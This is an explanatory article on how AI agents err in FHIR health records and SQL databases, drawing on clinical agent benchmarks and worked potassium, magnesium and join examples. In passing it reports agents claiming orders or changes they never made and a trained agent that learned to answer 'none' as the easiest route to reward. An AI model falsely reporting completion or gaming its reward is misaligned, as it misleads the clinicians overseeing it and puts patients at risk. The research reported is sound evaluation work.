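# How AI agents fail when they work in health records and databases

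## How an agent works in a health record or a database

An AI agent is a language model that uses other software to carry out a task. It calls a tool, reads the result and calls another, until it marks the task as finished. Agents now look up results, place orders and change records in business databases and in electronic health record systems (EHRs), the software hospitals and clinics use to store patient data and orders.

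Agents also make a recurring set of operational errors in health records and databases. An agent may search a patient's procedures for something the hospital filed as a measurement, treat a three-day-old laboratory result as current, send an order again after losing the reply to the first, or report a change that the system never made. Most of these errors have little to do with medical knowledge, and agents make them on tasks they can otherwise do. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) took the tasks that each of nine model configurations solved under normal conditions and reran them with faults in the tools. Agents without added protection failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of those runs. Business software is no easier for agents. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5, reached the goal and passed every process and protection check in 64.0% of its runs.

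### The loop, reads and writes

The model only produces text. Software around it, which many researchers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness gives the model an instruction and a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model writes a tool call, such as a search for one patient's potassium results. The harness runs the call and adds the reply to a transcript, which the model reads before writing its next call. The run ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a step limit. The agent's environment consists of the stored data, the schema that organizes them, the tools, the server's replies and the local rules.

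A tool call is either a read, which fetches data without changing it, or a write, which creates, changes or deletes data. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the record is in some state $s_t$. The agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the instruction and the replies so far, $o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}$. It then receives a new reply $o_t$, and the record moves to state $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$. For a read, $s_{t+1} = s_t$. If the agent successfully places an order, which is a write, $s_{t+1}$ contains that order.

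The agent never sees $s_t$, only the replies to its own queries. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinician, who also has to open the right parts of a chart. But a clinician's screen will often show allergies or active orders that nobody searched for, and an agent gets no such help unless someone builds it in. If a patient already has an active potassium order and the agent never searches the medication orders, nothing in its transcript shows that the order exists.

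The same goes for writes. The reply to a write is one more observation, and it can differ from the record state, meaning what the system actually holds afterwards. (In the benchmark that most of this research uses, the two always differ, because the server acknowledges writes and saves none of them.)

### How FHIR divides up a patient's record

Most of the agents in this research access health records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and web interface for exchanging health data that the major EHR vendors support. FHIR splits a record into typed pieces called resources. Eight resource types cover nearly all the data that an ordering agent reads or writes.

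| Resource | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Patient | Identity: record number, name, birth date, sex |
| Encounter | One visit or hospital stay |
| Condition | A diagnosis or an entry on the problem list |
| Observation | A measurement, such as a laboratory result or a blood pressure |
| Procedure | Something that staff did to or for the patient |
| ServiceRequest | An order for a test, a procedure or a referral |
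| MedicationRequest | An order for a drug, with dose and route |
| Medication | The description of a drug product itself |

Some of these resource types are easy to confuse. When a physician orders a potassium test, the order is a ServiceRequest and the result is an Observation. A requested ultrasound is also a ServiceRequest, but the completed scan is normally a Procedure. A search of one type returns nothing from the others. In *FHIR-AgentEval*, Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues (2026) include confusion between resource types among the failures they tried to reduce.

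Resources point to one another through references. A MedicationRequest refers to its Patient, and it either contains the drug's code or refers to a separate Medication resource. A Procedure can refer to the Encounter in which it took place. Many simple questions therefore need more than one search. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) includes a question about whether a patient had a certain ultrasound-guided treatment during the first hospital visit. The agent found the right Encounter but had only one retrieval call, so it could not retrieve the linked Procedure. It answered either "no" or that it could not determine this, although the correct answer was yes.

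Requests travel over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The developer guide CareEvolution's *Building Requests* sets out the basic ones:

- `GET Patient/1234` reads one resource by its identifier.
- `GET Patient?family=Demoski&given=Helen` searches for all resources that match.
- `POST Patient` creates a new resource.
- `PUT Patient/1234` updates an existing one.

Each resource type has an endpoint, the address that accepts requests for it. A POST also carries a payload, the structured data to be written, such as the drug, dose, patient and date. HL7, which publishes the standard, also lists requests that delete resources, retrieve their change history, or combine several operations.

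Inside the resources, codes identify tests, drugs and procedures. LOINC codes name laboratory tests and other measurements; serum potassium is 2823-3. NDC codes name drug products on the US market. SNOMED CT is a broad vocabulary of clinical terms, including terms for referrals. Hospitals also add local codes, so a search with the wrong code can return the same empty result as a search for data that doesn't exist. In another *FHIR-AgentBench* case, the agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate had first fallen below 23 that day. It searched for 9279-1, the correct LOINC code for respiratory rate, got an empty result and concluded that no such observation existed. The dataset stored respiratory rate under the local code 220210 and included a value of 21 from 2 a.m.

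### The same work in a database

Business systems and many hospital data warehouses keep their data in relational databases instead. *MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) treats health records and relational databases as variants of one setting, in which an agent queries and updates records through FHIR requests or SQL, the standard language for databases.

A database table holds facts of one kind, roughly as a resource type does, and each row is one record. A key identifies the row. When a row in the results table stores the key of a row in the patients table, that stored key does the job of a FHIR reference. A query for the latest potassium result might read:

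```sql
SELECT value, unit, taken_at
FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 'S6474456' AND test_code = 'K'
ORDER BY taken_at DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

A query combines tables with a join, which matches rows by their keys. A single join can answer a question that would take several FHIR searches. But a join on the wrong column may still return rows that look plausible.

Health records and databases handle writes differently. A FHIR POST creates one resource, while a single SQL `UPDATE` changes every row that satisfies its `WHERE` condition, or the whole table if there is no condition. A database can also group several statements into a transaction, and their changes become permanent only when the program issues a commit. Until then, a rollback undoes them all. If a clinic wanted a drug order and its follow-up test to exist together or not at all, it could put both inserts into one transaction. If an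 agent sends two separate POST requests instead, the drug order can go through while the request for the test fails.

### MedAgentBench

Much of what researchers know about these errors in health records comes from MedAgentBench, a test that a Stanford team released in January 2025, and from later tests based on it. Earlier tests had mostly used written cases to measure medical knowledge, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). The team wanted to know whether models could also do the tasks that draw on that knowledge, such as retrieving data, ordering tests and prescribing.

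Physicians wrote the benchmark's 300 tasks, which fall into ten families of 30. Each family uses one instruction with different patients. The tasks run on a FHIR server with about 785,000 records from 100 patient profiles. The profiles are derived from real patients, with identities removed and dates shifted. The agent has nine functions. Six search for patients, laboratory results, vital signs, conditions, procedures and medication orders, and three create vital sign records, medication orders and service requests. The agent has up to eight rounds, and in each it can send one GET request, send one POST request or finish.

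Each task has an instruction, which states what the clinician wants, and a context, which gives facts set by the hospital. The instruction might be to replace a patient's magnesium if it is low. The context then gives the laboratory's code for magnesium, the dosing rule, and the reference time, which the agent must treat as the present when it counts any time limit. Because the records are years old, the reference time is unrelated to the computer's clock. Real clinicians seldom give such full instructions. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, in *MedAgentBench v2*, consider the instructions overly explicit for that reason, which makes the benchmark easier for agents than work on a ward would be.

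In five of the ten task families, the agent only reads data. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the other five, in which the agent may have to write data. One involves recording a measurement, and another involves placing a referral. The other three call for an order only if a laboratory value, or its age, meets a condition, so the correct action is sometimes to order nothing.

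The Stanford team tested twelve models, with one attempt per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed the most tasks, 69.67%, compared with 64.00% for GPT-4o and 4.00% for the weakest, a small Mistral model. Claude completed 85.33% of the read tasks but 54.00% of those that could involve a write.

These figures are now out of date. An agent that Chen and colleagues redesigned around GPT-4.1 reached 91.0%, and 98.0% once it also kept notes on its past mistakes. Longer tasks remain difficult. Liu and colleagues adapted tasks from real consultations between physicians that take 27 tool calls on average, and GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models they tested, completed 46% of them. On the 75 tasks of *HealthAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 57.3%, against 32.0% for its predecessor Opus 5, so these scores are rising quickly too.

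### One task, request by request

The ninth MedAgentBench task family is a useful example because it requires a search, a comparison, a calculation and two linked orders. The agent must check the patient's most recent potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium according to the dosing instructions. It must also "pair this order" with a potassium test at 8 am the next day.

The context gives the laboratory's code for potassium (K), the codes for the drug and the new test, and a potassium threshold of 3.5 mmol/L. The date is 13 November 2023. For every 0.1 mmol/L below the threshold, the agent should order 10 mEq of oral potassium. A milliequivalent (mEq) measures an amount of dissolved salt by its electrical charge; for potassium, the number is the same in mmol/L and mEq/L.

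The agent starts with a read:

`GET Observation?patient=S6474456&code=K&_sort=-date`

The server returns a bundle of potassium results, newest first. Suppose the newest is 3.2. The next step needs no request. The agent compares 3.2 with 3.5, finds it low and works out the dose:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{3.5 - 3.2}{0.1} \times 10 \text{ mEq} = 30 \text{ mEq}$$

Then it sends two POST requests, one to the MedicationRequest endpoint and one to the ServiceRequest endpoint. Their payloads contain, in essence, the following.

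| Content | Replacement potassium | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | S6474456 | S6474456 |
| Code | NDC 40032-917-01 | LOINC 2823-3 |
| Amount and route | 30 mEq, by mouth | none |
| Date | ordered 13 November 2023 | due 14 November 2023, 8 am |

The agent orders the repeat test under its LOINC code, although it searched for the old results under the laboratory's own code, K. It then finishes, having used four of its eight rounds.

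If the newest value had been 4.1, the correct run would have been shorter. The agent would have searched once, ordered nothing, and finished. *ART* (2026), another benchmark, shows a run of this kind for magnesium. The agent searched by code and patient, found a value of 1.8 mg/dL, which is above the lower limit of 1.7, and rightly ordered nothing. The log still lists the run as incorrect, probably because the agent returned a sentence instead of the reference answer's format, the pair "1.8, false".

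Errors can enter at any of these steps. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct MedAgentBench runs and planted one error in each copy, using eight types of error. Here is how each type would look in the potassium task.

| Point in the run | Error | In the potassium task |
|---|---|---|
| Search or order | Wrong patient | A request carries another real patient's record number |
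| Search | Skipped check | The agent orders potassium without looking up the level |
| Reading the reply | Invented value | The agent cites 2.3 when the server returned 3.2 |
| Decision | Ignored result | It orders potassium at 4.1, or orders nothing at 3.2 |
| Drug order | Dose off by a factor of ten | 3 mEq or 300 mEq |
| Drug order | Swapped unit | 30 mg in place of 30 mEq |
| Either order | Wrong code | A valid code for some other drug or test |
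| Final answer | False completion | The agent reports an order it never sent |

The consequences vary. Ghafouri's rules place a tenfold overdose in the highest harm category, which ranges from permanent injury to death, and a tenfold underdose one level lower. No clinicians reviewed these ratings, so they are best treated as a rough ordering.

Other researchers describe errors that are not on this list. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a magnesium task allows only results from the last 24 hours, but the agent reads a value from three days earlier and so misses an order the patient needs. Once the time filter is corrected, the agent has the right value but picks the wrong dose. Chen and colleagues' agent misinterpreted the word "pair" in the potassium instruction and planned the repeat test whether or not the potassium was low. They concede that a human reader might do the same. An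 agent can also fill in every field of an order correctly but send it to an address that the server rejects.

Even a perfect run of the potassium task has another weakness. The agent never checks whether someone has already ordered potassium that morning, and after sending its own orders it never checks that they are in the record. The instruction requires neither check, but the four unused rounds would have been enough for both.

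How often each kind of error occurs depends heavily on the model and the tools. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives a rough count for recent models on general office-type tasks, using a separate model to sort 648 cases where an agent had failed all three of its attempts. Picking the wrong tool and reporting an action that never happened each accounted for only 2.5% of these cases. In most of the failures, the interface accepted the agent's calls, but the agent passed the wrong values or misinterpreted the results.

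## Finding the right patient, record type and code

To decide whether a patient's potassium level is low, an agent must first find the level. In FHIR, this means identifying the patient, choosing a resource type and a code, following any references and collecting every page of results. Mistakes in these steps seldom produce an error message. If nothing matches the request, the server returns an empty bundle marked as a success, so an empty reply doesn't prove that the patient has no such record. A single malformed search parameter can also produce an empty bundle, according to Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*.

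### Identifying the patient

When an agent chooses the wrong patient, by contrast, its later searches still return real data. Suppose a clinician gives only the name Helen Demoski, and a search returns two women. If the agent takes the first entry, it may treat one woman's potassium level based on the other's blood test.

To prevent patient mix-ups, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has long told staff to use at least two patient identifiers, a goal that Ghafouri cites. An agent can do the same by adding a birth date to the search and stopping if more than one patient still matches.

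Records can also contain conflicting information about which patient they belong to. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, Klang and colleagues tested whether agents notice this. They gave each agent ten visit records from one patient, drawn from real emergency department data. The agent had to copy the diagnosis codes from the visit headers into the patient's record, and it could enter "UNKNOWN" or abstain if it was unsure. The researchers tampered with one of the ten records by replacing the whole header with another patient's, changing one digit of the medical record number, or shifting the patient's age.

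Across 1.2 million tool calls, six models mostly copied the codes despite the mismatches. GPT-4.1 marked a swapped header as unknown in 17.4% of runs but never caught either of the two subtler changes. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and under 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it omitted a response in 12.6% of cases.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more careful. The task was to copy codes, not to check identities, so the results probably reflect what agents do by default more than their ability to compare two record numbers when asked.

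Comparing two record numbers doesn't need a language model. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, recommends deterministic checks on patient identifiers before an agent acts. Most clinical FHIR resources contain a reference to their patient, so the harness can compare that reference with the requested patient and reject any mismatch. The protective layer that Zhan and colleagues built does this and then rereads the requested patient's record. But this check can't help if the agent picked the wrong Helen Demoski at the start, because all the references will match one another.

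### How much of the record agents find

The most detailed evidence on the remaining steps comes from *FHIR-AgentBench*, released in September 2025. Its 2,931 questions already contain the patient's number, so they test everything after identification. The questions come from EHRSQL, a collection built from the queries of more than 200 healthcare professionals, and each came with a database query that answers it. The researchers reran those queries on MIMIC-IV, a large set of de-identified hospital records, and listed every FHIR resource that each answer depends on. They could then measure an agent's search separately from its answer. If $R$ is the set of resources a question needs and $\hat{R}$ is the set the agent retrieved, then

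$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Low recall means the agent missed relevant records, and low precision means it fetched many irrelevant ones. A second model graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders on 97% of a sample of 500.

The average patient has about 9,000 resources, which take up about 3 million tokens as text, far more than the models could read at once. Four fifths of the questions need at most two of these resources. The rest need about 70 on average, up to a maximum of 2,257. It is hard to predict the number from a question's wording, because the same question about another patient may need a very different number.

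The researchers compared five agent designs. Some agents had a query generator for writing complete FHIR searches, including codes and dates. Others had a simpler retriever that could fetch either all of a patient's resources of a given type or a single resource by its identifier. Some could also write Python code to process what they fetched. Single-turn agents had one chance to retrieve data, while multi-turn agents could look at the results and search again. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, the five designs scored as follows.

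| Design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, query generator | 0.46 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Single-turn, retriever | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
| Single-turn, retriever and code | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Multi-turn, retriever | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Multi-turn, retriever and code | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

Searching repeatedly raised recall, but answers improved only when the agent could also write code. A likely reason is that code can filter thousands of records in memory, whereas an agent without it has to read them, and every model here had a limit of 32,000 tokens. On questions about Observations, the multi-turn agent answered 0.7% correctly without code and 37% with it. But on questions about Encounters, correct answers fell from 89% without code to 79% with it.

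The model mattered much less than the design. With the best design, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B all scored between 44% and 50%.

Irrelevant records reduced accuracy even when the agent had retrieved every record it needed. Among questions with perfect recall, agents gave more correct answers when precision was higher. Even at the highest precision, accuracy was well below 100%, so better searching would not have prevented all the errors.

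The averages hide large differences between record types. These are the results for the best design.

| Records the question needs | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 1.00 | 100% |
| Procedure | 0.99 | 81% |
| Encounter | 0.98 | 79% |
| Patient | 1.00 | 57% |
| Observation | 0.64 | 37% |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 0.20 | 14% |

The overall precision of 0.35 is also inflated because questions with no matching record count as 1.0. For Observation questions, precision was 0.02, so on average about 98% of what the agent fetched was irrelevant.

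### Choosing the resource type

In one *FHIR-AgentBench* question, the agent had to count how many times a patient had "ostomy (output)" since a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body. The agent retrieved the patient's 98 Procedures, found none with that name and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, because each measurement of the output is recorded as an Observation, even though the surgery itself is a Procedure.

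Only the first step of the agent's logic was wrong, and its code ran without errors. Zero is a plausible answer for most patients, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to search elsewhere when its first search finds nothing. An agent that finds no ostomy output among the Procedures, for example, can try the Observations before it answers. This works only if the design allows a second search and the agent makes one. The multi-turn agents in *FHIR-AgentBench* could search again but still often went wrong at this step. Listing in the tool description where the hospital files fluid outputs, vital signs and imaging would remove some of the guesswork.

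### Choosing the code

Once the agent has the right resource type, it has to pick out the right entries. The respiratory rate search described earlier failed at this step because of a local code, and such failures seem to be common. On Observation questions, single-turn agents that wrote their own queries had a recall of 0.09, against 0.41 for those that fetched all of the patient's Observations. The researchers name overly specific queries as a typical failure of the query generator, but a query can be too narrow in other ways too, so codes may not explain the whole gap.

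Knorr and colleagues recommend schema discovery, in which the agent looks at how the server stores some of its records before writing a filter. Their instructions to the agent include the line "If unsure about a resource's schema, print a sample first." For the respiratory rate, the agent could have listed the names and codes of the patient's Observations and found "Respiratory Rate" beside its local code. MedAgentBench supplies the laboratory's code with the task, so its scores are weak evidence of how well agents find codes themselves.

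Searching for a test by name can also return the wrong test. In another *FHIR-AgentBench* case, the agent had to count a patient's hemoglobin tests since July 2184 (the dataset shifts dates into the future to protect patients). It fetched all 176 Observations and kept those whose text matched "hemoglobin". It counted three, but only two had the code for the test in question, 51222. The third was a different laboratory item with "hemoglobin" in its description.

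Drug names vary as well. The MIMIC-IV records include both "Lorazepam" and "LORazepam", and a case-sensitive search for one misses the other.

Relying on codes can also cause errors, because some entries don't have one. Chen and colleagues asked their agent to discontinue a patient's QT-prolonging medications, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. These included two orders for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. The agent cancelled one but missed the other, which had no code and mentioned ondansetron only in free text. Nothing in the run looked wrong, because the agent had found and cancelled an ondansetron order.

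Neither codes nor names are enough alone. To count hemoglobin tests, the agent should go by the code. When a missed entry is dangerous, such as when stopping a drug, it should search by code and then read the names of all the remaining active orders, which is usually a short list. Chen and colleagues would go further and have the agent only recommend starting or discontinuing medication orders, with a physician making the final decision.

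### Following references and filtering visits

Agents scored worst on medication questions in *FHIR-AgentBench*, mainly because the prescription records refer to a drug's record instead of naming the drug. One question was how often a patient had been prescribed famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during the last hospital visit. The agent correctly fetched 4 Encounters and 77 MedicationRequests. It then searched the field where a MedicationRequest can name its drug directly, but these records lacked that field. Each request instead pointed to a separate Medication resource, so the agent found no match and answered 0. The correct answer was 1.

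A patient's record can mix requests of this kind with requests that name the drug directly. An agent that handles only one form correctly may therefore find some of the patient's drugs and miss the others, which is harder to notice than finding none.

A better tool can do part of the work. FHIR allows a search to request the referenced resources along with the main ones:

`GET MedicationRequest?patient=1234&_include=MedicationRequest:medication`

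Knorr and colleagues built something similar into their retrieval tool. When the agent asks for a patient's Medications, the tool first finds the patient's MedicationRequests and then fetches every Medication they refer to. The agent still has to match the two lists by identifier, and their results show that it doesn't do this reliably.

Agents make a different error with Encounters. The query returns valid records, but more than the question asked for, and the agent has to know what a hospital means by a visit. In one case, the agent had to count how many times a patient "came to the hospital" in the past year. It found two Encounters and answered 2, but one was an outpatient visit, and the expected answer was 1. The agent never filtered for the class code `IMP`, which FHIR uses to mark inpatient stays. Agents also confused the current stay with earlier ones.

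### Collecting every page

A FHIR server usually splits a long result into pages, and each page contains a link to the next. If an agent stops after the first page, it has a valid reply with real data, and that link is the only sign that results are missing.

Tool builders sometimes create the same problem themselves. Chen and colleagues limited each search to 200 items to save tokens, while the program that graded the agent could retrieve up to 5,000. They acknowledge that some of the agent's recorded errors may come from this limit rather than its reasoning. A single search with that limit would return less than a tenth of the 2,257 resources that one *FHIR-AgentBench* question needs.

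How much a missing page of results matters depends on the question. If the server lists the newest results first, the latest potassium value is on the first page and the agent doesn't need the rest. But a count, an average or the date of a first diagnosis can be wrong if any page is missing. A statement that the patient has no order for a drug can also be wrong, and this is more dangerous because the agent may then place a second order.

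It makes sense to leave paging to software, since following a link takes no judgement. The protective layer by Zhan and colleagues collects the further pages automatically. If a tool has to limit its results, it can show this with a label such as "200 of 1,340 results". *FHIR-AgentBench* covers only part of this problem. It leaves out questions about groups of patients, partly because waiting for page after page would have taken up most of the running time.

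### Training an agent on the server

Knorr and colleagues trained a model on the server itself instead of writing better tools or instructions. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough for a hospital to run on its own machines, and had it practise on *FHIR-AgentBench* questions. The agent had six turns per question, and in each turn it could use the retrieval tool, use a Python tool or submit its answer.

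The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and its successful attempts become more likely. For each question the agent made eight attempts. An attempt earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if another model judged the answer correct and its format was right, and 0 otherwise. The training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

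Training makes the steps of attempt $i$ more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, their outcomes provide no difference to learn from. The first two training recipes kept such groups and reached 64% and 62% on 424 validation questions. The third removed them and reached 77%.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct at least once in five attempts |
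|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | not reported |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.7% | 79.7% |

The trained model beat much larger ones, even though it had six turns and the untrained Qwen models had twelve. Training seems to have done more than make the agent consistent, because before training it could answer fewer than half of the questions even with five tries (last column). A physician checked the judge's verdicts on the validation answers from an earlier training run and agreed with 96.2% of them.

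Knorr and colleagues conclude that small open models lacked specialization rather than capacity, since the agent learned how this server stores its data. That is plausible, but the agent was trained and tested on the same server, which held the records of 100 patients from one source. The researchers did not test how well the skill transfers, and a hospital with other local codes might have to repeat the training.

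The agent improved unevenly across record types. It first learned to answer that no record exists, and only later learned to work with Encounters, Observations and medications. After training, it still had trouble with medication questions. It followed the reference from MedicationRequest to Medication correctly in some runs but not in others, and most of its remaining failures involved references of this kind.

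### When the right answer is that no record exists

About 24% of the *FHIR-AgentBench* questions have an empty answer. The researchers kept them deliberately because clinicians do ask about tests that never took place. But these questions make the scores harder to interpret, since an agent whose search fails can give the same answer as one that searches correctly and finds nothing.

In the validation set that Knorr and colleagues used, the correct answer to 110 of the 424 questions is "none". An agent that never searched and always answered "none" would therefore score about 26%, which is higher than the untrained Qwen3-8B scored. During training, the agent learned to give this answer first because it was the easiest way to earn a reward. As it got better at finding data, it lost some of its accuracy on these questions.

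Agents also make the opposite mistake of answering when the record doesn't support an answer. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, the multi-turn agent without code answered only 9% of the empty questions correctly, compared with 74% for the one with code. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases, and every system committed to an answer more often than the evidence in the record allowed. For some systems, up to a fifth of the correct verdicts came from an investigation that the case writers had explicitly ruled out, which checking only the final answer would have missed.

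An agent can test an empty result by repeating the search without the code. If the broader search also returns nothing, the patient number or the resource type may be wrong. If it returns hundreds of Observations, the agent can look through their names for the measurement it wanted. It should then report what it searched as well as what it found, such as "No potassium result under code K or 2823-3 among 412 Observations", so that a clinician can check it.

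### The same errors in a database

A mistaken search in SQL is more likely to return data. Suppose a hospital wants a patient's lowest potassium level during stay 502, which was in November. The `lab_results` table contains three potassium values for this patient.

| patient_id | stay_id | test_code | value | taken_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S6474456 | 501 | K | 2.9 | 3 March |
| S6474456 | 502 | K | 4.1 | 11 November |
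| S6474456 | 502 | K | 4.0 | 12 November |

A second table, `stays`, has one row for each hospital stay. The agent writes this query:

```sql
SELECT r.value
FROM lab_results AS r
JOIN stays AS s ON r.patient_id = s.patient_id
WHERE s.stay_id = 502 AND r.test_code = 'K'
ORDER BY r.value
LIMIT 1;
```

The query runs but returns 2.9 instead of the correct answer, 4.0. The condition `s.stay_id = 502` selects the November stay, but the join attaches every result for the same patient, including the one from March. The join should have used `r.stay_id = s.stay_id`. Under the dosing rule in the potassium task described earlier, a result of 2.9 would lead to an order for 60 mEq of potassium for a patient whose level is normal.

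Both columns exist, the types match and the patient is right, so the query runs without an error. The agent could have caught the mistake by selecting `r.stay_id` and `r.taken_at` along with the value, because the result would have included a date in March. Counting the rows before applying `LIMIT` would also have helped, because there were three rows instead of two.

Local naming causes trouble here just as it does in FHIR. *FHIR-AgentBench* reused the EHRSQL questions and found that some of the original queries relied on unstated assumptions, for example that "SpO2" means the entry called "oxygen saturation pulse oximetry" in MIMIC-IV. It added these assumptions to the questions where an agent could not fairly be expected to guess them. An agent in a hospital's own data warehouse would need the same kind of information from a data dictionary or from the people who maintain the tables.

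Agents have scored low on recent tests of harder database work, although these tests measure more than searching. *AGENTEHR* (Liao, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more than 19 tools for exploring MIMIC databases, including keyword search, fuzzy matching and direct SQL. The agents had to predict clinical decisions such as diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. Scores are F1 values, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 0.25 with an ordinary agent loop, and GPT-5 mini averaged 0.23. Much of the difficulty lies in the predictions themselves, so these scores don't measure the share of queries that went wrong.

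In long searches, many agent designs replace the older part of the growing transcript with a summary. In tests by Liao and colleagues, this lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's average from 0.25 to 0.22. They attribute the drop to summaries leaving out exact syntax, numbers, and details that seemed irrelevant at first but mattered later. Agents with such summaries often used up all 100 turns looking for information they had already seen. The researchers' own method keeps the full transcript and adds a summary to it. Combined with a store of lessons from earlier cases, it raised Grok's average to 0.29. In tests on the diagnosis task, most runs of the method took 20 to 40 turns.

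## Applying time limits, thresholds and conditions

An agent that has found a patient's magnesium results still has to decide which ones count. Clinicians may ask for "the most recent" value or values from "the last 24 hours", or request a new test if the old one is "more than a year old". The agent has to turn each phrase into a query with exact limits, compare the result with a threshold, and work out whether the instruction requires an order. Mistakes in these steps are hard to spot because the agent is using real results from the right patient.

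### Turning a time phrase into a query

All of these phrases count from the reference time, $t_0$. If the time limit is $w$, a result from time $t$ counts when

$$t_0 - w \le t \le t_0.$$

A language model has no clock, so it must get the current time, $t_0$, from its instructions or a tool. In a FHIR search, the agent sets time limits with prefixes such as `ge` (at or after) and `le` (at or before). Suppose $t_0$ is 10:15 on 13 November 2023 in universal time (UTC), which timestamps mark with a `Z`.

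| Phrase | Search parameters |
|---|---|
| Most recent magnesium | `code=MG&_sort=-date&_count=1` |
| Magnesium in the last 24 hours | `code=MG&date=ge2023-11-12T10:15:00Z&date=le2023-11-13T10:15:00Z` |
| Last HbA1c more than a year old | `code=A1C&_sort=-date&_count=1`, then compare its date with 13 November 2022 |

The minus sign sorts the results from newest to oldest, and `_count=1` limits them to one. In its search rules, HL7 recommends this combination for finding the latest record. If the agent leaves out the sort, the server determines the order.

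An agent can easily turn the condition "more than a year old" into the wrong search. A search for results from before 13 November 2022 finds something for almost anyone with long-standing diabetes, including a patient who was tested last week. The agent has to fetch the latest result and then check its age.

The same mix-up occurs in databases. *EHR-Complex* (2026) describes a question about patients whose first hospital stay of any kind included both a diagnosis of colonic diverticulosis (small pouches in the bowel wall) and a certain kidney test. A query that instead finds each patient's first stay with both also counts people who were first hospitalized for a broken leg and met the two conditions in a stay years later. Such queries usually run without an error message.

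Some time limits count from an event, so the agent has to know whether to use the event's start or end. *ESL-Bench* (2026) tests agents on simulated data from wearable devices and health exams. One sample question is how a user's step count changed after they started a jogging routine, compared with the 14 days before. An agent that counted the 14 days back from the end of the routine would compare the wrong days. Events in this dataset last 88 days on average, although half last four days or less, so counting from the wrong end can shift the window by months.

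### An invented example

Suppose it is 10:15 on 13 November, and a patient has three magnesium results. The patient and all the values are invented.

| Sample taken | Magnesium (mg/dL) | Age at 10:15 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November, 09:50 | 1.4 | 24 h 25 min |
| 12 November, 14:00 | 1.7 | 20 h 15 min |
| 13 November, 05:00 | 2.0 | 5 h 15 min |

The latest value is 2.0, but an unsorted list may put the earlier value of 1.4 first. An agent that takes the first entry would then treat a deficiency that has already gone away.

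For the 24-hour average, the value of 1.4 falls outside the window by 25 minutes, so the answer is $(1.7 + 2.0)/2 = 1.85$. If the agent filters by date without a time, it gets a different average.

| Filter | Values it returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact 24-hour window | 1.7, 2.0 | 1.85 |
| FHIR, `date=ge2023-11-12` | 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 | 1.70 |
| FHIR, `date=2023-11-13` | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| SQL, `BETWEEN '2023-11-12' AND '2023-11-13'` | 1.4, 1.7 | 1.55 |

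In FHIR, a date without a time covers the whole day, so the search from 12 November starts at 00:00 that day and goes back more than 34 hours. When SQL databases compare a date with a timestamp, they usually treat the date as midnight at the start of that day, so the SQL query stops at 00:00 on 13 November and misses the morning's result. A FHIR search with the same two dates would return all three values.

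If the hospital gave magnesium whenever the 24-hour average was below 1.8, two of these three faulty filters would lead to an unnecessary order. But an agent using the filter from 12 November could still sort the results and correctly give the latest value as 2.0, so a test of only the latest value would not reveal the faulty filter.

Exact limits don't help if the record has only a date. Under HL7's rules, a stored date matches a search if any part of that day falls inside the window. A result dated "12 November" would appear in the 24-hour search even if a nurse drew the blood at seven that morning.

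### Clocks, time zones and ignored filters

Time zone errors can shift the search window by hours. Suppose the hospital is in Chicago, six hours behind UTC, and the times in the example are local. If the agent copies the local time but marks it as UTC, the search starts six hours too early, at 04:15 in Chicago, and includes the 1.4. In Delhi, which is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, the same mistake would start the search at 15:45 local time and miss the 1.7.

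HL7 calls time zones "a very difficult area" and advises servers to correct for them where possible. If neither the search nor the record has a time zone, the server should assume its own. Including the time zone offset in every timestamp is safer, whether the agent or the harness adds it.

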